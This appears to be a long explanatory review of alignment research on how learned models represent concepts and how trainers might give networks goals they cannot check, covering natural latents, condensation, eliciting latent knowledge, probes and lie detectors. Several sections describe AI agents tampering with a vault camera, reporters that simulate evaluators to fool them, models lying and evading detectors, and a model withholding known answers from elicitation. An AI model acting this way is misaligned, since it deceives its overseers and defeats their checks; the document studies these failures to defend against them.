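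If the condition holds for every concept that varies between classes, the learner can recover each one separately, up to their order and a reversible change in how it represents their values. It doesn't need to assume that the concepts are linear or of a particular type. Another standard approach needs 2n + 1 classes for n concepts, or 21 for ten, a requirement that Zheng and colleagues avoid. If only some concepts meet the condition, the learner can still recover those from the comparisons.

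Some concepts still cannot be identified. If every breed of dog in the data barks and is furry, comparing breeds cannot separate barking from fur. The theorems also assume that the concepts are independent once the class is known, and that different combinations of concepts never produce the same image. The second assumption fails in the vault example if someone pastes a photograph over the lens, because different states of the vault then produce the same image.

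Zheng and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic data. The concepts they recovered matched the true ones more closely when the data met the theory's structural conditions than when it did not. They also trained models on real images. In pictures of pullovers, the three concepts with the largest variation appeared to be sleeve length, torso length and shoulder width. This evidence is weaker because the researchers named the concepts by looking at how the images changed.

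### Natural latents

These remedies all assume something about how the world produces the data. Wentworth and Lorell instead ask what one agent can check about its own latent variable to be sure that another agent's model will contain it too. Their two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>, but may explain them with different latent variables.

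A natural latent meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> are independent once the value of the latent variable is known.
- **Redundancy:** the value can be worked out from X<sub>1</sub> alone, and also from X<sub>2</sub> alone.

The temperature of a gas is the standard example. If a container of gas has settled to a single temperature, anyone can estimate it precisely by measuring either of two well-separated portions, so temperature satisfies redundancy. Once they know the temperature, the detailed motion of the molecules in one portion provides no further information about the other, so it also satisfies mediation.

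Many variables meet only one condition. The bias of a die mediates between two rolls, but nobody can work it out from a single roll. The bias comes close to meeting both conditions if X<sub>1</sub> is the first 500 rolls and X<sub>2</sub> is the next 500, since either batch gives a good estimate.

#### Why any mediator determines any redundant variable

Suppose M mediates between X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>, and R is redundant, meaning that X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> each reveal it. Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem is that anyone who knows M can work out R.

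To see why, suppose M did not determine R, so that for one value of M, R was equally likely to be "hot" or "cold". You could work out which from X<sub>1</sub> alone or from X<sub>2</sub> alone. But X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> are independent given M, so the two results would also be independent and would differ half the time. They can't differ, because both are the value of R. Two independent results can always match only if there is just one possible result, so M must determine R.

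Suppose Alice's latent variable is natural, and therefore redundant. Bob's is a mediator because it fully explains the connection between X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>. By the theorem, Bob's variable determines Alice's. If Bob's is natural too, each determines the other, so they carry the same information.

Conversely, Alice's variable must be natural if she wants a guarantee that covers every latent variable Bob might use. Bob could use X<sub>1</sub> itself, which trivially mediates because X<sub>2</sub> adds no information about X<sub>1</sub> once X<sub>1</sub> is known. The guarantee then requires that X<sub>1</sub> alone determine Alice's variable. Bob could equally use X<sub>2</sub>, so X<sub>2</sub> alone must determine it as well, and these two requirements together make up the redundancy condition.

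#### A coin with an unknown bias

Both results still hold approximately if the conditions hold approximately. Wentworth and Lorell express the error as an entropy, which is the average uncertainty about a variable, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a toss whose result is certain has an entropy of 0.

In the worked example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and computes the median, which in effect records whether most flips were heads. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median is only approximately redundant, because the two batches can give different medians if the coin is nearly fair.

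Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. A thousand flips determine a coin's bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in real doubt only for coins within 0.03 of fair. These make up about 6 per cent of all possible coins, and each contributes roughly 1 bit.

The theorem's bound is the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, so knowing the bias leaves at most 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. A more careful proof lowers the bound to 0.058 bits, and the actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

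For a two-valued variable, an average uncertainty of 0.12 bits could mean an error rate of about 1.6 per cent everywhere, or complete uncertainty in 12 per cent of cases and none in the rest. The coin is closer to the second pattern. The difference matters for a goal because, as with automated ontology identification, an agent may seek out the cases in which the translation fails.

### What this gives someone setting a goal

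In the vault with two sensors, the diamond's presence mediates between the daily reports but is not redundant, because a single report leaves 0.47 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about it. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee, and the model with the control box shows that a translation can fail.

If each sensor takes 100 readings a day, with independent errors, and the diamond is either there all day or away all day, then the readings from either sensor alone show almost certainly whether it is there. This makes the diamond's presence very nearly a natural latent. Any model that makes the same predictions and explains the connection between the sensors must contain this information.

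A model that contains this information need not represent it as a diamond. A variable for a control box that chose each morning whether both sensors would mostly report a diamond would carry the same information. The two variables differ only when someone intervenes, because moving the diamond changes one and tampering with the signals changes the other. An agent whose goal referred to the box would therefore have a reason to tamper. Natural latents ensure that a translation exists within the data the two agents agree on, but a designer who wants the goal to refer to the diamond itself needs data in which the signals no longer match whether the diamond is there.

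The theorem also requires considerable agreement. Alice and Bob must assign the same probabilities to X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> and divide the world into those two parts in the same way, though they can disagree about everything else. But people may want an AI because it predicts better than they do, and then they and the AI may disagree even about the parts of the world that matter for the goal.

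Exact natural latents are rare. They exist only if some quantity calculated from X<sub>1</sub> always equals a quantity calculated from X<sub>2</sub>, and the two parts have nothing else in common. Wentworth and Lorell say that the interesting cases are usually approximate. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, a post that tries to fill gaps in their work, calls natural latents "finicky" to find because the requirements are so strict.

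Demski's example of depression shows how strict the conditions for a natural latent are. If depression were a natural latent over someone's sleep and mood, a doctor could diagnose it from sleep alone. Poor sleep has many causes, so depression doesn't qualify, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a more detailed model of the symptoms will contain it.

According to the same post, latent variables depend on the environment an agent has observed. Aliens arriving on Earth might lack human concepts at first and acquire some of them by looking around. Language models have mostly observed human text, so a variable that is natural for someone who handles balls and dogs may not be natural for them.

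The theorem guarantees that Bob's variable determines Alice's, but it doesn't give the rule for computing Alice's from Bob's. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents still have to do the hard work of discovering which words refer to which natural latents. A designer therefore still faces the binding problem, although with fewer candidates.

#### Concepts to test the theory on

Gas temperature is an unusually tidy example, and people mostly care about other things. *A Test Suite for Concepts* complains that work on natural latents keeps returning to a few cases, such as gases, dogs and biased coins, while discussions of human values concern ideas like loyalty and goodness. The post proposes a wider range of concepts on which to try the mathematics:

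| Kind of concept | Examples |
|---|---|
| Roughly rigid objects | Balls in general, one particular ball, oranges |
| Matter without a fixed shape | A closed volume of gas |
| Living things that act | Dogs in general, one particular dog |
| Ideas with a less direct link to physical matter | Monogamy, consciousness |

The list is a starting point, and the calculations still need to be done. It leaves out verbs, adjectives, and the relation between an object and its parts.

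Commenters doubt that some familiar concepts would pass. Rocking chairs, stools and aeroplane seats look very different, but we group them together because one person can sit on them. An agent that never sits might have no use for the category. One commenter mentions studies in which dogs group objects more by size and texture than people do, which may mean that the usefulness of a concept depends on an agent's goals.

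Honesty is a harder case and matters more for AI safety. An ant trap deceives ants into carrying poison home, but few people would call the person who set it dishonest. The commenter who gives this example suggests that honesty applies only between agents that communicate with each other, and worries that a superintelligent AI might see people the way people see ants. Another commenter argues that the meaning of "honesty", like that of "pest" and "contamination", includes a value judgement. If so, an agent could predict everything people say and do without distinguishing honest from dishonest behaviour as they do.

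The theorem only concerns variables that meet its conditions, so these doubts don't refute it. But they suggest that the concepts most likely to meet those conditions, such as temperature and solid objects, are the ones designers need the least help with.

### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable, but a realistic model has many latent variables, some relevant to nearly everything and others to small details. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, is about when two collections of these variables must correspond.

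Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory with the example of an information desk. The clerks keep their answers in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks one or more questions at once, and the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that the clerk carries as little text as possible. Ordinary compression would put everything into one dense book, which the clerk would have to fetch for even the smallest question. Condensation instead favours a separate notebook for whatever several answers have in common.

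In a small example from *Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026), a fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Three words are then chosen at random, each from "cat" and "dog" if the topic is animals, or from "hammer" and "saw" if it is tools. The data contain 4 bits, one for the topic and one for each word. The table compares three ways of filing the data by how many bits a clerk has to read.

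| Filing system | Word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word in its own notebook | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| A topic notebook with tags for all three words | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| A topic notebook with tags for words 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Least possible | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The second system is a perfect condensation, because the clerk reads exactly as much information as each question needs. In the third, the notebook for word 1 has to repeat the topic, so the clerk reads the topic twice when a question involves word 1 and another word. Whether a system is a perfect condensation therefore depends on both which concepts it contains and which observations it assigns them to.

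Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same data must correspond. For any group of observations, the set of latent variables that contribute to every observation in the group carries the same information in both condensations. An approximate version holds for nearly perfect condensations.

*A summary of condensation* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that the agreement between natural latents is a special case. In the example, the topic is a natural latent, since any word reveals it and the words are independent once it is known. Any natural latent gives a simple condensation, which here puts the topic in one notebook and what is left of each word in its own notebook. Condensation also handles several levels at once. In Gillen and Chiang's main example, points fall into four clusters that form two groups, and the centre of each cluster and each group has its own latent variable.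 For a perfect score, any one observation must be enough to work out every latent variable that contributes to it, which is much like redundancy.

#### Where condensation is hard to apply

Demski points out that some data have no condensation that is even approximately perfect. The theory also does not account for the amount of computation required, and its results rely on the artificial rule that a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. It does not provide a method for finding a good condensation.

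*Research directions in condensation* (2026) discusses a further problem with scale. The simplest agreement results require latent variables to be well separated, so that an agent can infer a broad one without relying on the details of a narrow one. A tree and one of its large branches may not be separate enough, because the branch needs its own variable, but someone who hasn't seen it may not know the tree's overall shape.

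The post uses a random walk, in which a number goes up or down by 1 at each step, as an example where two models' variables don't match one to one. The models might summarise the same walk by recording its position at different times. A few variables in either model would then nearly determine each variable in the other. This could still be enough for a goal, because a utility function can take several variables as input, but the designer would have to specify how to combine them as well as which to use.

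Kirchner made a first attempt to apply the score to neural networks. He compared three ways of extracting features from a network's internal activity. One was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes this activity with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The others were principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, and random directions.

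On artificial data with seven planted concepts, the sparse autoencoder got 86 per cent of the way to the best possible score. It also did best on the opening words of children's stories, with both a small network and GPT-2, an early language model. Principal component analysis did better on a task where the shared concept was which of 50 words came first. The sparse autoencoder used its few features for single words, while principal component analysis split the 50 words into broad groups.

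The results suggest that the score reflects how well a method suits the data. But Kirchner notes that he did not test the theorem itself, which would require checking whether two good representations contain the same concepts.

### Whether trained networks converge

If useful concepts are largely fixed by the world, networks that learn separately should end up with similar ones. Wentworth and Lorell see signs of this in the fact that babies can learn new words from a handful of examples, and that parts of different neural networks can be merged successfully. They also cite a 2024 paper by Huh and colleagues that proposed the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which holds that as networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text.

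*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of the evidence for the hypothesis came from how researchers measured similarity. On many measures, wider networks score higher by chance, even when their representations are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons and two 48-layer networks give 2,304, so deeper networks have more chances of a high score.

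To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that, for example, images no longer matched their captions, and measured how much similarity remained. They then counted only similarity above that level. After this correction, the trend towards greater similarity in larger networks mostly disappeared from measures that compare whole representations. The trend remained when they checked whether two networks place the same samples close to a given sample, but the distances to those samples did not converge.

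*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changed two things at once. The neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while the measures of whole representations are global and use them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that also ignores exact distances. For each network, it finds the set of links that joins all the samples with the smallest total length, then counts how many links two networks share.

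More capable networks agreed more on both these links and neighbours. When You and colleagues also required the lengths of the links to match, agreement fell and the trend flattened. They found the same pattern with videos and text. Networks therefore seem to converge on which things are related, both nearby and across the whole data set, but much less on how far apart they are.

This gives some support to the idea that different learners pick up the same structure, but it doesn't establish that they have the same variables. The factors u and v in the earlier example are a rotation of brightness and position, and a rotation leaves every distance unchanged. Two networks could therefore have identical neighbours, links and distances while no variable in one matched any single variable in the other. A person could still recover brightness as a combination of u and v, but would need labelled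 examples or other evidence to know which combination to use.

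## Giving a neural network a goal its trainers cannot check

Designers of neural networks rarely write a utility function over named variables. Instead, trainers give feedback on the network's behaviour, and an optimisation procedure adjusts its parameters so that later behaviour gets better feedback. This feedback takes the place of a written specification, and it can depend only on what the trainers observe. They can reward a network for the diamond being there only through evidence, such as the camera showing a diamond or the belief of someone who has watched the video.

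### A reward predictor that reads a latent state

Some agents already calculate rewards from latent variables. Dreamer, a series of reinforcement-learning agents by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, trains several networks to model its environment. One turns each image and a memory of earlier steps into a latent state. Another predicts the next latent state from the present one and the agent's action. A third, the reward predictor, estimates the reward from the latent state. The agent can improve its behaviour by simulating sequences of latent states and adding up the predicted rewards.

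This resembles Hibbard's two-step calculation, in which the agent learns a model and then computes utility from the model's variables. But Hibbard's utility function comes from a specification, whereas Dreamer learns its reward predictor from the rewards it has received. The predictor estimates the average reward the agent observes in each latent state.

Suppose a vault agent of this kind gets a reward of 1 whenever the camera shows a diamond. Its latent state records whether the diamond is there and whether a photograph covers the lens. With enough data, the reward predictor will learn these values:

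| Latent state | Predicted reward |
|---|---|
| Diamond there, lens clear | 0.99 |
| Diamond gone, lens clear | 0.01 |
| Photograph over the lens, diamond there or gone | 1 |

Guarding the vault is then worth 0.892 and pasting the photograph over the lens is worth 1, the same values as for an agent whose goal is about the image. The agent therefore pastes the photograph, even though it has a variable for the diamond.

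If nobody used a photograph during training, the data don't determine the last row. The predictor might happen to base its predictions on the diamond's presence, in which case the agent would guard the vault. But if the agent ever tries the photograph and keeps learning, it will receive a reward of 1 and update its predictor to rely more on the image.

A latent state helps an agent plan efficiently and keep track of things it can't currently see, which is enough when the reward is reliable. In 2023, the third version of Dreamer learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft. Unlike a vault, the game keeps an exact record of what the player is carrying, so the agent was rewarded for a diamond only when it had one.

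### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), the source of the vault example, describes a similar agent whose trainers rely on human judgement. A predictor takes the video so far and a possible plan, and predicts the rest of the video. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, another model learns to predict their judgements, and the agent searches for plans that will get a favourable judgement. Many plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, so the agent may choose one that replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera.

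The predictor must account for the tampering somewhere in its calculations to predict that the camera will still show a diamond after a robbery. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training an AI to report this kind of information honestly. If people could ask whether the diamond was still in the room and get an honest answer, they could reject the bad plans without understanding how the tampering worked. Christiano and colleagues argue that answers to such narrow questions may be enough to define an acceptable utility function for a very powerful AI.

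The obvious method resembles automated ontology identification. The trainers add a "reporter", a part of the network that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. They train it on easy cases, such as recordings of a weak AI running the vault, and hope that it also answers honestly in harder ones.

Two very different reporters would do well in this training. One is a direct translator, which converts the predictor's variables into the ones people use. For example, the predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag". The translator finds the diamond's coordinates and reports which of those locations they match.

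The other is an evaluation simulator (Christiano and colleagues call it a "human simulator"), which answers with what a person would conclude from the predicted video. If a thief has covered the lens with a photograph, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the evaluation simulator reports that it is there. An agent that searches for plans with good reports from the evaluation simulator therefore has an incentive to fool the camera.

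If people label every training case correctly, the two reporters give the same answers and get the same score. But if people make mistakes that a reporter can predict, the simulator scores higher, for the same reason that "button press" fitted the strawberry labels better than "strawberry" did.

#### Better labels

The trainers could try to add cases where appearances mislead people but someone knows the truth. Suppose the vault's camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of. A human operator uses flaw 9 to tamper with the camera, and an observer who checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong. If the operator supplies the label, a reporter that imitates this observer gets the answer wrong.

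However, another simulator could imitate an observer who checks all 100. It would match every label an operator could supply but still miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that no person knows.

Trainers could extend human knowledge with the help of AI assistants, but training a network to predict something may take far fewer resources than getting assistants to explain it. If the network learns facts that the assistants never find, the simulator can imitate a person with assistants and still fail to report those facts. People could instead adopt whichever model of the world predicts best, but that model might have no variable for diamonds or robbers, which would bring back the problem of changing ontologies.

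### What feedback cannot guarantee

Friedl and colleagues formalize this difficulty as a theorem. They represent training as a causal influence diagram, in which circles stand for facts about the environment, squares for the agent's decisions and diamonds for the reward, with arrows from causes to effects. In their weather example, sunshine affects the agent's measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, but neither the agent nor its developers observe it directly. The diagram therefore has arrows from sunshine to the measurements but none to the reward.

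The theorem depends on a distinction between truthful and honest answers. An answer is truthful if it gives the variable's actual value, and honest if it gives the value that is most probable under the agent's model. A football referee who trusts linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time will occasionally repeat a wrong offside call, which is honest but not truthful. A referee who wrongly believes the linesmen have taken bribes may overrule a correct call, which is also honest but not truthful.

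Rewarding truth is still a good way to encourage honesty. If a video review always finds the right answer and the referee is rewarded for each correct call, the referee's best policy is to make the call that seems most likely to be true. Friedl and colleagues also prove that, in suitable environments, honest and truthful policies are the same for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations determine the answer, because the agent's model becomes accurate enough to give the true answer a probability above one half.

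A problem arises when the evaluator can be wrong. Suppose an agent sees 1,000 plans for the vault, each with the resulting video, and says for each one whether the diamond is still there. The agent understands every plan, but the evaluator sees only the video. The table shows how many answers the evaluator would mark as correct.

| Evaluator's mistakes during training | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
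|---|---|---|
| A photograph hides a theft in 20 cases | 980 | 1,000 |
| Random slips in 20 cases | 980 | 980 |
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The first row illustrates the first theorem. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that does as well as possible in training is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if the agent can tell from what it observes that the evaluator's verdict will probably differ from the truth. Random mistakes don't have this effect, because the agent's best guess about the verdict is then also its best guess about the truth.

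The second theorem covers the last row. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other circumstances. If the training method chooses arbitrarily among the agents that do as well as possible in training, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The proof uses an agent whose goal is always to match the evaluator. In training, matching the evaluator gives the same answers as reporting the truth, so the agent gets a perfect score. A method that could return any agent with a perfect score could return this one. When the agent later receives a photograph that fools the evaluator, it gives the wrong answer even though its model of the vault is accurate.

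#### How far the theorems reach

The second theorem proves that a dishonest result is possible but does not give its probability. It follows almost directly from the definition of indifference, so its main contribution is to clarify which methods it covers. If the evaluator could still be fooled somewhere outside the training cases, more feedback of the same kind, however accurate, cannot guarantee an honest result.

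Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its trainers share the same variables and that each question refers clearly to one of them, which means the agent has already solved the binding problem for the word "diamond". Removing this assumption would make the trainers' task harder and raise the question of what an honest answer is when nothing in the agent's model corresponds to what people ask about, as in the example of ghosts.

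They also assume that the agent makes no mistakes about what it observes, and that the evaluator has an accurate model of the world. They consider the second assumption too optimistic, but it favours the trainers. The first theorem, but not the second, also requires that the agent's answer affect only its reward. This is a serious restriction because people often act on an AI's answers.

### Preferring one capable agent to another

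The theorem does not rule out training methods that favour honest agents over simulators with the same score. Christiano and colleagues look for such methods by adding a penalty to the reporter's training that depends on how the reporter calculates its answers. For each penalty, they try to imagine a case in which training still favours the simulator.

| What the trainers penalise | Why this may favour the direct translator | How the simulator may still win |
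|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning | The translation gets more complex as the predictor's model grows |
| Computing time | The translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached | The training cases may need only easy inferences about what people would believe |
| Use of late steps in the predictor's calculation | The predictor works out what happened before it works out the video | What people will believe may be settled before what happens |
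| Working with many different predictors | The translator depends on one predictor's variables, while the simulator needs only the video | The simulator can check for one particular predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |

The third row involves an unusually careful robber, who first tampers with the camera so that it always shows the diamond, and who will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether the robber will take it. A reporter that stops as soon as it can predict people's beliefs will therefore finish before one that must predict whether the diamond is actually safe.

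Another idea is to compare answers across similar plans. If people can easily see tampering in one video but not in a nearly identical one, a reporter that mentions it only in the first case is probably a simulator. None of these penalties meets Christiano and colleagues' standard, which rejects a method once they can describe one plausible case where it fails. They chose this standard because they fear that a method that works for today's AI could fail soon after AI surpasses people. The standard reveals little about how often the penalties would work in practice, and the researchers think some combination of them may be promising.

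### Reading the variable from the network's activity

Trainers can also look for the variable inside the network. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and its activity at each layer is a long list of numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. For example, if the activity is (2, −1), the weights are 1.5 and 0.5, and the constant is −0.5, the total is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, which becomes a probability of 0.88. Researchers usually fit the weights to examples with known answers and leave the network unchanged.

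A successful probe shows that the network's activity contains the information in a simple form, but not that the network uses it. To test that, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the behaviour changes as expected.

#### Searching for truth without labels

Labels are exactly what trainers lack in the hard cases. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore tried to find a probe for truth using only the rules of logic. They gave a model each question twice, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". If p and n are the probabilities that the probe gives to the "yes" and "no" versions, the best probe minimises the average over all the questions of

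(p + n − 1)² + min(p, n)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when the probe gives one of the answers a probability of 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a penalty of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Without the second term, a probe that always answered 0.5 would get a perfect score instead of a penalty of 0.25.

The method answered 71.2 per cent of questions correctly on average, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers (after correcting for a bias towards one answer) and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels. Misleading text also affected it less. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the text, the accuracy of the model UnifiedQA fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the method's stayed above 80 per cent.

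Hänni points out that this is a specification by role, like those of David Lewis. The designer writes down how truth relates to negation, then searches for something in the network that fits. Restricting the search to features the network has learned might rule out artificial matches, but Hänni expects some relations will always have too many matches. For instance, a search for a network's utilities might look for a quantity that obeys the axioms of expected utility, but the expected value of any quantity, such as a sum of money, obeys them too.

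The search for truth has the same weakness. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can get a perfect score by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe has a penalty of zero if it gives the two versions of each question probabilities of 1 and 0 when the question has an even number of letters, and 0 and 1 otherwise. This is close to Newman's objection that we learn almost nothing about things from the pattern of relations among them.

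A probe can't necessarily compute every such property, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested what the method finds in practice. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The probe's accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, the same as guessing, and in many runs it had learned to detect which word ended the prompt. When the prompt instead included the opinion of someone named Alice, the probe learned to detect her opinion. The method seems to find whichever feature is most prominent, which was truth in the original tests.

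Even when the feature is truth, the method doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever direction gave the higher accuracy. This is the same problem as in Hibbard's reversed program, and a few labels are enough to solve it.

#### Models that know better than they answer

Probes trained with labels did better in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, an early test by Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023). The researchers trained 96 models to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes if it contained the name Bob. On addition problems, for example, Bob's answer is the correct sum with its first digit increased by one. They fitted probes only to Alice's easy questions, then tested them on Bob's hard ones. This corresponds to training a reporter on cases that people understand and relying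 on it in cases they don't.

Mallen and colleagues measured how often a probe ranks a true statement above a false one. On hard questions, a probe that followed Bob's mistakes would rank them correctly 53 per cent of the time, and one with the best access to Alice's knowledge would do so 87 per cent of the time. The best kind of probe closed 75 per cent of this gap, reaching just under 80 per cent. When the questions were no harder than those in training, it closed 89 per cent of the gap. The method of Burns and colleagues closed 54 per cent of the gap on hard questions when the researchers fitted it to Alice's easy questions, but only 15 per cent when they fitted it to everything, including Bob's questions.

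The probes worked best in the middle layers, which suggests that the models first work out the right answer and only later adjust it for Bob. The test was fairly easy, because nothing in the training encouraged the models to hide what they knew. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a harder test, in which a model withholds solutions to problems about security flaws in code, although its written reasoning contains signs that it has found them. The model resisted every elicitation method the researchers tried, but they don't claim that it would resist all methods or that it reasons about its overseer in each case.

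#### Measurement tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the vault into a test. Measurement tampering means interfering with several measurements at once, so that they all indicate success when the task has failed. In one of the paper's four data sets, the vault is a list in a short computer program. A "protector" and a "robber" each change the program, which then measures how shiny and how hard the contents are and prints a description of them. The robber might take the diamond while a hard rock passes the hardness test and altered code outputs the expected shine and description.

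The researchers provided 5,000 simple programs in which the measurements were always right, and 20,000 more complicated ones in which they might be wrong. In about 10,000 of the complicated programs, all three measurements indicated a diamond, but in a fifth of those the diamond was gone. The task is to distinguish the cases where the diamond is present from those where it is gone, without any labels for the complicated programs. A detector that relied on the measurements alone could do no better than chance, because they are positive in both cases.

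Roger and colleagues found techniques that beat simple baselines on most of the data sets but fell short of what a model could do with the true labels. They wrote the tampering into the examples by hand, so the tests don't show how well the techniques would work against an AI that had learned to tamper during training.

#### Newer lie detectors

Much of the later work concerns lies, where a model's answer differs from what it represents internally. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) points out that previous benchmarks often confuse deception with ignorance, and so blur the earlier distinction between honest and truthful answers. Detectors often fail on new types of lies, especially those that a reader couldn't spot from the conversation alone. Linear probes also often fail when a statement changes from positive to negative, as from "The sky is green" to "The sky is not blue".

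*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes on models that play characters with false beliefs. All eight are linear and differ mainly in their training examples, which determine how well each probe separates lying from whatever else accompanies it. Some probes that their developers present as deception detectors are in effect trained to detect lies. If every lie in the training data is also role-play, the labels fit both lying and role-play, an ambiguity that can arise in any specification by examples.

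### Using a readout as the reward

If a probe tracks the right variable, trainers can use its output as a reward. The goal then depends on a variable inside the network that they don't observe in its answers. But training may change the network's activity or its answers in ways that raise the probe's output without improving the behaviour.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to reduce false claims by Gemma-3-12B-IT, a language model from Google. A larger model with web search checked claims in Gemma's answers to about 20,000 questions on subjects such as biology, law and history. The researchers then fitted probes to these verdicts. Some probes detect doubtful claims, and others estimate whether Gemma has properly withdrawn or corrected them. During training, Gemma's reward for dealing with a doubtful claim depended on the second kind of probe and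 on whether the response was readable and relevant.

The complete system made 58 per cent fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of this reduction came from Gemma making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 13 came from correcting or withdrawing claims, and 35 from inserting these corrections into the answer as Gemma wrote it, which led Gemma to write the rest more carefully. The original model with the same probes and inserted corrections achieved about half of the total reduction, so a large part of the benefit came from monitoring with the probes, not from the reward.

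Prasad and colleagues calculated the rewards from the activity of a frozen copy of the original model, so training could not change the representations that the probes read. When they later ran the reward probes on the trained model's own activity, the probes picked out good corrections just as well. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4, compared with 63.6), so it had not simply become vaguer. The researchers warn that more optimisation might produce a different result.

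The experiment is also evidence that a network can represent information that its written output doesn't reflect. The researchers generated 256 possible corrections for each false claim. When they used the probes to choose among them, the success rate was nearly 15 percentage points higher than when they used Gemma's written ratings.

However, the trainers could check this goal. The larger model had already verified the claims used to fit the probes, and the same kind of check measured the final result. The probes mainly saved money. Their rewards cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for the larger model. The theorem of Friedl and colleagues does not settle whether such a probe would remain right about claims that no one can check.

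#### Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a less favourable case, in which the feedback rewards lies that go unnoticed. Their data set has about 65,000 pairs of answers, one true and one that contradicts information in the prompt. In one example, an app's log records that it recommended unsuitable content to children, and an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened. The researchers fitted a linear lie detector to 5 per cent of the data and used it to help label the rest. The simulated labellers usually preferred lies that the detector missed, but nearly always preferred the truth when it caught the lie.

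The experiments mainly used Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta. Many of the trained models were honest despite the incentive to lie. Models that learned from a fixed set of answer pairs lied in fewer than 25 per cent of their responses at realistic levels of detector accuracy. When a model instead learned by generating answers and receiving scores for them, training with a detector that caught 95 per cent of lies produced a model that lied in 8 per cent of its responses. In less favourable conditions, training produced models that lied in most of their responses and usually evaded the detector.

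Cundy and Gleave recommend using detectors that catch more than 90 per cent of lies, keeping the model close to a trusted honest version, and monitoring it with separate detectors not used in training. They tested fairly small models on one data set, and it isn't clear how the results apply to larger models. Detectors tend to be more accurate in larger models, but larger models may also need fewer examples to learn where a detector fails.

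#### Whether the readout survives training

Several projects in 2026 use internal signals in training. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) proposes them as a reward for systems that look up documents before answering. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses probes to train models towards safer and more honest behaviour, and measures whether behaviour improves and whether researchers can still detect the unwanted property afterwards. It compares linear with non-linear probes, one probe with several, and frozen probes with ones that trainers keep updating.

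*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) offers some encouragement. After reinforcement learning had pushed models into giving the same verdict every time, a probe fixed before that training still found information in them that their answers no longer expressed. The paper also cites a finding that such a probe stays largely reliable even when its score is part of the reward, provided training does not backpropagate through the probe. In another cited result, a probe fitted to programming tasks could still tell cheating code from honest code after training, while probes for deception in general did much worse.

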